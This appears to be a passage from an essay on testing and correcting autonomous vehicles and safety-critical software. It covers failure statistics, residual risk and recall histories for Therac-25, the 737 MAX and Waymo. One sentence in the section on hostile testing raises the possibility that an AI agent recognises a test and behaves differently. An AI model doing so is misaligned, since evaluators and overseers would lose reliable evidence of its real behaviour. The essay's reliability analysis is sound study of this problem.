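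The San Francisco crash adds a cause that the other cases only hint at, which is that emergency behaviour gets far less practice than ordinary driving. Suppose a fleet has ten collisions in every million miles, and a person ends up under the car in one collision out of 50. The fleet would have to drive five million miles, on average, for this to happen once. The software also has to respond when its information is worst. Cruise's roof sensors couldn't properly see what was close to the car or beneath it, and the software had just lost track of the pedestrian. Uber's pause, which took effect only in an emergency and assumed an attentive operator, is a milder case.

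### Unforeseeable and unforeseen

An error is *unforeseeable* if nobody could have predicted it from what people knew at the time. It is *unforeseen* if somebody could have predicted it but the people responsible did not. Other errors were foreseen, but the warning had no effect or arrived too late. The difference matters for the first-generation problem because organisations need to learn from harm only when an error is unforeseeable. They can find the other errors by asking better questions or listening to people who already know the answer.

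After an accident, it is hard to judge fairly whether the designers should have foreseen it. Investigators trace the one sequence of events that led to the accident, and each step looks obvious. The designers faced thousands of possible sequences, nearly all of them harmless. It is therefore safer to rely on what people wrote or did before the accident than on what a reasonable engineer should have thought of.

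The four cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because people died or were severely injured, and investigators tend to look for preventable causes because they can make recommendations about those. The cases can show that some deadly errors were foreseeable, but they can't be used to reliably estimate what proportion were.

Of the four cases, the San Francisco accident is the easiest to call unforeseeable. Fox Business reports that Exponent concluded the car could not have predicted it. That is hard to dispute if it means predicting that a Nissan would throw this woman into the next lane, but designers don't need to predict events in such detail. Koopman notes that the woman might just as well have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the Cruise car's lane, and that the car had all the information it needed to recognise that someone stuck in traffic is in danger. Exponent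 itself listed the failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor.

The defence is even weaker for the dragging, because anyone who designs a car to drive among pedestrians can foresee that it may hit one and that the person may then be under it. A rule that the car must stay where it is after hitting something it can't identify, until a human has looked, would have worked even if its designers had not foreseen the Nissan's role in the crash. However, a car that stops dead in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance, and San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars that obstructed emergency crews. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Neither report shows that anybody at Cruise had raised the danger before October 2023, so the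 error was probably unforeseen rather than ignored.

The Tornado falls somewhere in between. The air force had foreseen that a transponder might fail and had a procedure for pilots to follow. The procedure depended on pilots knowing about the failure, but nobody seems to have noticed that some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. An engineer could have discovered this on the ground by cutting the power in different ways and watching the warning light. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended modifying the system so that the warning would come on in every case.

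Uber knew the hazard of jaywalkers well enough to include it in its training course. But the company apparently hadn't worked out how its software would treat a jaywalker whose classification kept changing. To do that, it needed to know that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, and that a person pushing a bicycle is hard to classify. The first fact was part of Uber's own design, and a trial with a bicycle and one of its motorised dummies might well have revealed the second.

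Dhahran is the clearest case of an error that somebody had foreseen. The project office had the Israeli measurements two weeks before the attack and a correction nine days before it. But its officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running a Patriot for eight hours at a stretch, and they never used the measurements to calculate when the system would stop working. The calculation was simple, since a gate that shifts by 20% in eight hours will shift by 50%, the point of failure, in 20 hours. When the Scud arrived, the battery at Dhahran had been running continuously for more than four days.

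## How much testing can show before fielding

Testers often have no warning like the one the Israeli crews gave about Patriot. They can still run a system in realistic conditions and use the number of failures to estimate the *residual risk*, the rate of harm from faults that nobody has found yet. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on that rate, and a longer test gives a lower limit.

### The rule of three

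Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of killing someone in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

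*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a car drives 3,000 test miles without killing anyone, testers can say with 95% confidence that it kills fewer than one person per 1,000 miles. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would have included a death.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without killing anyone.

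The required distance is shortest if nobody dies during the test. With one death, it rises to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years at the death rate of human drivers.

It is even harder to show that a car is slightly better than a person. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a car that is 20% safer would need about 5 billion miles of test driving to show it. A car that is 10% safer, the launch standard Kalra later recommended, would need about 22 billion. The test fleet would need 1,000 years to cover the distance Americans drive in two and a half days. A regulator therefore could not use test drives to enforce the 10% rule.

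Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. American drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car might avoid nearly all the minor collisions that people have and still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes at full speed.

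All these figures assume that neither the car nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, who has worked on software reliability since the 1980s, states this assumption in a defence of the RAND study, which Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Strigini says the study's conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident.

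### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met the same limit in aviation long before they tried to build self-driving cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight-control system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure.

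They also examined a possible shortcut, in which testers repair each fault they find, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

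Systems that act rarely and that testers can run fast are an exception. If a system receives one input a day, and testing one input takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the target in about 16 months. An emergency shutdown system might come close. But a car or an aircraft handles many inputs every second, so testing its software at normal speed saves no time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test says about the future. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the software, they found:

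chance of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

where *t*₀ is the number of hours the software has already run without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. The chance of another 10,000 is 9%, and of another 100,000 only 1%. A clean year of testing therefore gives an even chance of a second clean year, and very little assurance about a fleet that will be in service for decades.

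Software may still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using very many of them, and the engineers who built them could not have proved it beforehand.

Regulators had dealt with this in two ways. For airliners, they set no numerical limit on software errors and instead required good engineering practice, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. British nuclear inspectors would not accept a claim that any safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to have a separate safety mechanism. The British rule seems better because it works even if the software is worse than its makers believe.

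### Why a new version weakens the old evidence

A repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one than it removes. Littlewood and Strigini could see only one way to gain high confidence that the repair had not done this, which was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. They also knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody could calculate how much of the record from before the repair still applied.

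This is a serious problem for cars that receive frequent updates. If the fleet of 100 cars gets new software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. By the rule of three, a month without a death shows only that the version's death rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, a limit about 150 times the human rate. Even after 12.5 years of monthly updates, no single version would have passed the test.

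Throwing away the record after every small update would be wasteful, though, because engineers usually have some reason to think the new version is no worse, and this belief should carry some weight.

### What prior evidence adds

*Conservative Bayesian inference* takes such beliefs into account without exaggerating them. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and few people could justify so detailed an opinion. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the car meets its design goal." The method then uses the detailed opinion that fits this statement and gives the lowest confidence after the test.

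Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used it to recalculate the RAND figure. In their example, the company aims to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor is 90% sure before any road test that it has succeeded. The most pessimistic opinion that fits gives a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is only just deadlier than a human. These cars are the hardest to tell apart by a clean test. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal and *p* the human death rate, the number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is:

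*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (*p* − ε)

= ln(2.11) / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost the same test mileage as RAND calculated. One who starts with 90% needs a quarter of that, but the test raises their confidence only to 95%, so most of the final confidence comes from whatever justified the 90%.

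Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple safety system that can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods because it doesn't use machine learning. The record of similar systems could also help, if someone has counted how many that passed the same checks turned out to be safe. This is reasonable in principle, but the Uber and Cruise crashes show that an assessor also has to know how the safety system works with the rest of the car.

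The method can also be applied when the company releases a new version after the old one has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch because the assessor had a strong opinion about how safe the old version was, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

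The same calculation applies when the car stays the same and its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The numbers are illustrative, not from a real fleet, but such a large reduction for a change of season suggests that a record in Phoenix might count for little in Boston.

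These calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. If the cars drive the same streets at the same hours, a million miles may provide far less evidence than a million independent ones would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to cases where the assessor doubts that the tests are independent, and finds that this doubt eventually undermines the confidence gained from a long run without failures. A series of four-hour Patriot trials would be an extreme case, because every restart reset the system's clock.

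### Estimating what nobody has seen

A test fleet usually records many harmless surprises, and these contain information about the surprises still to come. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to use such information while working on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The *Good-Turing estimate* is:

chance that the next event is of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / total events

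Suppose the operators of a test fleet have logged 200 events in which they had to take control. They sort the events into kinds, such as a cyclist riding against traffic or a fallen branch, and find that ten kinds have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next event will be of a kind not in the log is about 10 / 200, or 5%.

To see why this works, imagine that any one of the 200 events had come last. If it was the only one of its kind in the log, it would have been a surprise. Ten of the 200 events were the only ones of their kind, and there is no reason to expect the next event to be very different from the ones before it.

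The estimate is rough when the log is short. By chance, the log could easily have contained six or 14 such kinds instead of ten, giving an estimate of 3% or 7%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reproduces a general guarantee. For a log of 200 events, there is at most a 6% chance that the probability of meeting something new is more than 12 percentage points above the average for logs of that length. For 20,000 events, the same guarantee holds with a margin of 1.2 points.

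A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind. Ed Olson, the head of the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of somebody walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). If the operators file this under "pedestrian", it belongs to a kind they have already seen, but if they file it under "pedestrian with a reflective sphere", it is a kind seen once and raises the estimate. The right choice depends on whether the software treats the two differently, which the operators may not know. They should also fix the categories before they look at the log, because choosing them afterwards could produce almost any estimate.

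The estimate gives only the total chance of a new kind of event. It doesn't predict what the event will be or whether it will hurt anyone, and it applies only while the cars keep driving in the same conditions. But it is easy to calculate, and regulators can ask companies for it. If the estimate is still 5% after a year of testing, the company's engineers have plenty left to learn about the road.

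A machine may also fail to learn a kind of condition that has occurred only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the estimate to machine learning by setting a minimum number of examples for each condition. It then estimates how often the system will meet conditions with fewer examples than that, including those with none.

### When rare triggers are very numerous

Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, has long argued that engineers can't make cars safe just by driving them and fixing the faults that show up. In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. One can meet 100 kinds of surprise. The other can meet 100,000, so each kind is much rarer. Both cars drive a billion test miles, and their makers fix everything they find.

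| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that testers see | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Good-Turing chance that the next surprise is new | Almost 0% | About 99% |

The last row follows from Koopman's numbers but is not part of his example. The two cars fail at the same rate throughout the test, so a regulator who counts only failures can't tell them apart. But each kind of surprise appears about ten times in the first car's log, while nearly every surprise in the second car's log is the only one of its kind.

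It is unclear which car is closer to reality, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the technical term for the second case. Ordinary software provides some evidence for the second case. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Roads probably vary even more than the inputs of an office computer.

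*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to a lottery jackpot. Someone who learned about lotteries from a sample of ordinary tickets would see many small prizes but probably no jackpot, although the jackpot matters most. Similarly, the ordinary driving that a machine learns from may include no severe crashes.

Such a car may still be safe enough to field. If only one unsafe surprise in 200 kills somebody, the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise causes one death per 200 million miles, about half the human rate, even though its makers will never identify most of its faults. Human drivers also face too many rare events to learn one by one. They manage because a general response, such as slowing down for anything odd, covers thousands of them. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly suggests that engineers should generalise from the road data to whole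 classes of unusual situations. A maker who does this well fixes many kinds of surprise at once, which raises the ceiling on what testing can achieve.

### Testing more without hurting anyone

Simulation is the cheapest way to add test miles. By 2020, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and more than ten billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. Engineers can replay a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes and let the simulated car crash instead of having an operator step in.

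If ten billion simulated miles passed without a death, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, a small fraction of the human rate. But this would be true only of the simulated world. If the simulator left out a condition that occurs in one real mile in 1,000, such as low sun on a wet road, and the car killed somebody once in every 100,000 miles of it, that condition alone would cause one death per 100 million miles driven, about the human rate. Another ten billion simulated miles would not reveal the problem. Song, Engström and Runeson reviewed the research and interviewed engineers for *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021), and found that keeping a simulation in line with the real world is difficult.

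Engineers can also learn more from the same amount of simulation by concentrating on dangerous situations. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. Most combinations of speed and distance are safe, so nearly all random tests end without a crash. Suppose records of real driving show that the gap is dangerously short in one situation out of 10,000. If engineers simulate only those situations and the car crashes in 20 of 1,000 runs, the overall crash rate is 0.02 × 0.0001, or two in a million. Random testing would take about ten million runs to produce the same 20 crashes.

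*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of this type that searches for dangerous cases as it runs. Such methods make it practical to estimate very low failure rates in a simulator. They can't correct errors in the simulator, and engineers who choose the dangerous situations by hand will miss any they thought were safe.

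A scenario library is a fixed collection of situations that every new version of the software must handle. It can include past crashes, near misses and cases that engineers have made up. It is especially useful for catching updates that bring back old faults. But the share of scenarios a car passes doesn't give its failure rate on the road, which depends on how often each situation occurs. In the example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. If a car fails in one of every 1,000 adverse scenarios and in no others, it fails about 50% more often in winter, though its score on the library is the same all year. A library also can't contain a situation that nobody has met or imagined, and engineers who use the same one for years may end up building a car that handles the library's scenarios better than it handles the road.

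On a closed course, the sensors, brakes and tyres are real, so testers can find faults that a simulator with perfect sensors would miss. But they can do only a small number of runs. If a car stops for a dummy 60 times out of 60, testers can conclude from the rule of three only that it fails less than 5% of the time in that one situation and weather. The best use of a closed course may be to check a simulator, as Thatcham Research's tests did for Volvo's.

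In a hostile test, people or programs deliberately look for inputs that make the system fail. They can find faults that ordinary use would take centuries to trigger, which matters if people will try to attack the system. Song and colleagues mention a man who pulled 99 mobile phones along in a child's cart and made Google Maps show a traffic jam. Engineers would not have found this fault through ordinary test driving. However, testers choose the worst cases they can think of, so the number of failures they find is a poor guide to how often the system will fail in normal use. If they find none, the system may be robust or they may not have been skilful enough. Every method here also depends on the system acting in a test as it would in use, which may not be true of an AI agent that can recognise a test.

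### What a safety case can honestly claim

None of these tests alone can justify fielding a car, so developers combine them in a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Three standards guide how developers handle hazards they haven't found.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even when nothing has broken, such as the gap in Cruise's design. Developers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the operating domain, and they search for unknown ones through analysis and testing. Nobody can directly measure how many unknown hazards remain, so developers have to argue that the residual risk is acceptable, and the statistics above limit how strong that argument can be.

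Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, a developer must produce a safety case and have it independently assessed. The developer must address a long list of possible problems or explain why they don't apply, and must keep checking after launch whether the assumptions still hold. The checks after launch are the most useful requirement for unknown hazards, because they may reveal a wrong assumption before it hurts anyone.

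*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that UL 4600 and IEC 61508 both encourage developers to use evidence from operation. They add that the usual principles for judging a changed system don't specify how much its earlier record should count, so assessors tend to accept all of it or none.

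Koopman and Widen (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, that the terms used in industry standards centre on hazards already identified and assume that a person is supervising the vehicle. Neither fits a driverless car on an open road. The criticism is fair, although no standard could tell engineers how to reduce a hazard that nobody has thought of. A standard can still require them to keep looking for hazards, to design the car to respond safely to things it doesn't recognise, and to state plainly how much they don't know.

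Suppose a company has driven one version of its software for 30 million miles in one city, with no deaths and ten injuries. Human drivers would have caused about 23 reported injuries over that distance. The company can say with 95% confidence that its cars injure fewer than 57 people per 100 million miles, compared with 77 for human drivers. The real advantage may be larger, since many minor injuries caused by human drivers go unreported. The company must add that the claim covers only this version in this city. *Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), describes assurance as "context-dependent and not once and for all".

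The company can claim much less about deaths. Its clean record shows only that the rate is below ten per 100 million miles, which is about nine times the human rate. The low injury rate, the simulations and the design of the brakes may still lead it to believe that its cars are safer. But Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) warn that evidence will rarely remove all doubt about such a claim, and the company should state how much doubt is left. Under the formula that gave 69 million miles, the company could claim 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers only if it had been 93% sure, before the first mile, that they were 100 times safer.

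## Whether harm leads to lasting correction

A company that puts a car on the road with this much doubt left is relying on its ability to correct faults as they appear. In the worked example about early sale, selling self-driving cars now is better than waiting only if the cars keep improving. Lin and colleagues assumed that makers correct bugs in the next version. That is true of frequent faults, but rare ones are much harder to remove, even if every repair works.

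### If every repair were perfect

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has 100 common faults, each of which strikes once per million miles on average, and 10,000 rare faults, each of which strikes once per billion miles. The first time a fault strikes, engineers notice, find the cause and remove it from every car at once, without breaking anything else. If a fault strikes *λ* times per mile, the chance that it is still in the cars after *m* miles is exp(−*λm*). Adding up all the faults gives:

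expected failures per mile after *m* miles = sum of *λ* × exp(−*λm*)

| Miles driven | Common faults left | Rare faults left | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 110 |
| 1 million | 37 | 9,990 | 47 |
| 10 million | 0 | 9,900 | 9.9 |
| 20 million | 0 | 9,802 | 9.8 |
| 700 million | 0 | 4,966 | 5.0 |

The failure rate falls elevenfold over the first 10 million miles but by only 1% over the next 10 million, far less than the early trend would suggest. The cars fail about 99 more times, each time because of a previously unseen fault, and the engineers fix all 99. But some 9,800 rare faults remain, and halving the rate takes about 700 million miles. In autumn 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. At that pace, 700 million miles would take nearly seven years.

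New faults can also more easily cancel out the benefit of late repairs. Once the common faults are gone, each repair removes only one failure per billion miles. If one repair in 1,000 introduced a new common fault, repairs would not lower the failure rate on average until somebody found that fault.

Edward Adams of IBM looked for rare faults in real software in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). His data are the source of Littlewood and Strigini's figure for faults that strike only once in 5,000 years. In the first of the nine products he studied, 1.9% of the faults struck a given machine about once every five years or more often. By a rough calculation from his figures, these faults caused two-thirds of all failures. The rarest 63% struck less than once in 1,500 years and caused about 2% of failures.

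This is better than in the model, where rare faults cause 9% of failures at the start. IBM could have cut its failure rate about fortyfold by fixing all but the rarest faults. Adams's data therefore support the belief that a first generation improves a great deal, though they are least reliable on the rarest faults, which few customers had reported. A fault that strikes each machine once every 5,000 years still strikes about once a year across 5,000 machines. Adams concluded that customers would gain little from installing repairs for most rare faults in advance, partly because the repairs could cause new errors.

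### The wrong diagnosis: Therac-25

The model assumes that engineers always find the right cause, but Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) twice failed to do so with its Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. The machine treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam fired with the target out of the way, the patient received a massive overdose. AECL's earlier machines had hardware locks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six people massive overdoses, and at least three of them died from their injuries.

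Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) describes how AECL responded to an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. AECL's engineers couldn't make the machine fail again. They guessed that a small switch had misreported the turntable's position, though they had no evidence that a switch had failed. They redesigned the switches and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In December, the machine burned a patient in Yakima, Washington. Seven months after the Hamilton accident, AECL told the Yakima hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused the burn and that the company knew of no similar injuries.

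The next overdose came in March 1986 in Tyler, Texas. AECL's engineers again couldn't reproduce the failure and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service. Four days later it overdosed a second patient.

This time Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the failure reliably. She had typed an X for X-rays, noticed the mistake, and changed it to an E for electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software missed the change. Because the failure required fast typing, it had appeared only once operators had become quick with practice, and engineers who typed carefully never saw it.

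Hager's diagnosis was correct but covered only one fault. AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used to go back and edit. In January 1987 the machine overdosed another patient in Yakima because of a different fault. The software added one to a one-byte counter on each pass through a set-up routine, and it checked the turntable only if the counter wasn't zero. A byte holds only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed a key at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong place.

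AECL finally added hardware to the Therac-25 that could cut off the beam whatever the software did, and no further overdoses followed. A hardware lock can protect against a fault that nobody has diagnosed. The previous model, the Therac-20, turned out to have the fast-typing fault too, but its locks had stopped the beam, and the worst result was a blown fuse. The Therac-25 was more dangerous than the Therac-20 because AECL had removed those locks without knowing about the fault they protected against.

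### A known fault in the air: Boeing 737 MAX

Sometimes the maker and the regulator identify the right fault after the first accident, but people keep using the machine. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was close to stalling. MCAS had done the same on the plane's previous flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew regain control. The crew's report left out much of what had happened, and the plane flew again the next morning.

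Within ten days of the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, while Boeing worked on new software. In December the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the design, according to a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The FAA let the planes keep flying. On 10 March 2019, MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

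An official who trusted the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes could think it reasonable to wait a few months for the repair rather than ground the planes, because the estimate covered about 4,800 planes over several decades. If each plane flew for 30 years, there would be one crash for every 9,600 plane-years of flying. Roughly 300 planes were in service during the 132 days between the two crashes, which adds up to about 110 plane-years, so the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of another crash in that time.

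The estimate was probably much too low, though the second crash could have been very bad luck. It assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly within about ten seconds, amid several misleading alarms, even though the Lion Air crew had just failed to do so. The Ethiopian crew followed part of the FAA's instructions and switched off the motor that was tilting the tail, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. The FAA had counted its warning to pilots as a partial fix before anyone had evidence that it worked.

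Boeing corrected the 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, only after a second crash led regulators to ground the plane. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The new version of MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once each time they indicate a risk of stalling, and cannot overpower the pilots. It has caused no crash since, so the correction has lasted.

### The school buses

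Waymo should be among the companies best able to correct errors, because it owns all its cars, the cars record their surroundings, and it can update the whole fleet within weeks. Still, it issued several recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. A *recall* is a manufacturer's formal notice to a regulator that a product has a safety defect and that the manufacturer will correct it, often with a software update.

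The first of these concerned school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes stopped and then drove on. The software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, without causing trouble around school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that used a new method to predict other road users' intentions. With this change, the older features could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on.

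Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a repair in all 3,067 affected cars. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but there had been no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka of NHTSA asked the company whether it would agree (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed the repair was sufficient.

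On 12 and 14 January 2026, Waymo cars were again involved in incidents with Austin school buses, which the NTSB is investigating. Human error may also have contributed. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a car stopped behind a bus that month and then drove on because a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. The software repair would not have prevented that mistake.

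In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The fact that most incidents came after the repair is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because the period after the repair was much longer. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, while the following year had about 36 weeks of school. If the repair had done nothing and the cars had driven the same distance every week, about 80% of incidents would have come afterwards. If only slightly more than half did, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters.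 Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is hidden, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. Either way, Waymo was wrong to think in December 2025 that the matter was closed.

### The closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones followed a similar course, but this time the authorities lost patience. The table combines Waymo's account of its June recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) with later events reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

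| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes near San Francisco, driving between the cones. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo repairs the software in 3,871 cars and resumes freeway driving from 25 June. |
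| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes. Waymo narrows the conditions in which the cars may use freeways. |
| 9 November | Three more incidents, in spite of the new limits. |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymo cars from its freeways. Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere. |
| 19 November | Waymo recalls 4,488 cars without having a permanent repair. |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The department told CBS News that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It will lift the freeway ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to such zones. Waymo says nobody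 was hurt in the 11 autumn incidents. At the end of November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a repair for the second lane recall (26E086).

There were 13 incidents in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, so the June repair made little visible difference to the count. The rate per freeway mile could still have fallen, since Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and expanded its service in August. Waymo hasn't published the freeway mileage needed to check this.

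It is also unclear whether the cars repeated the same fault. In April they failed to recognise signs that closed a ramp. In May some of them drove between cones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The autumn cases involved lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. These could be several faults that lead to the same failure. If so, Waymo may have repaired the first ones properly and then encountered the others, as in the model. The difference hardly matters to a road worker. A recall is meant to stop the cars from entering closed lanes, but a repair prevents only the entries whose cause the engineers have found.

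The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, the only ones that could then use freeways without a driver. The November recall also covers the sixth generation, so Waymo is not claiming that the newer system is free of the old weakness.

On 6 November, the day after the three cars entered the construction zone, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that a patrol car doing this weaves across the lanes with its lights flashing. He had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he stayed behind the patrol car. He expects Waymo to solve such problems one recall at a time. That will work for the common ones, but he also thinks there are "a million more what-ifs", which is too many to fix individually. The cars also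 need a general response, such as holding back whenever the police behave oddly.

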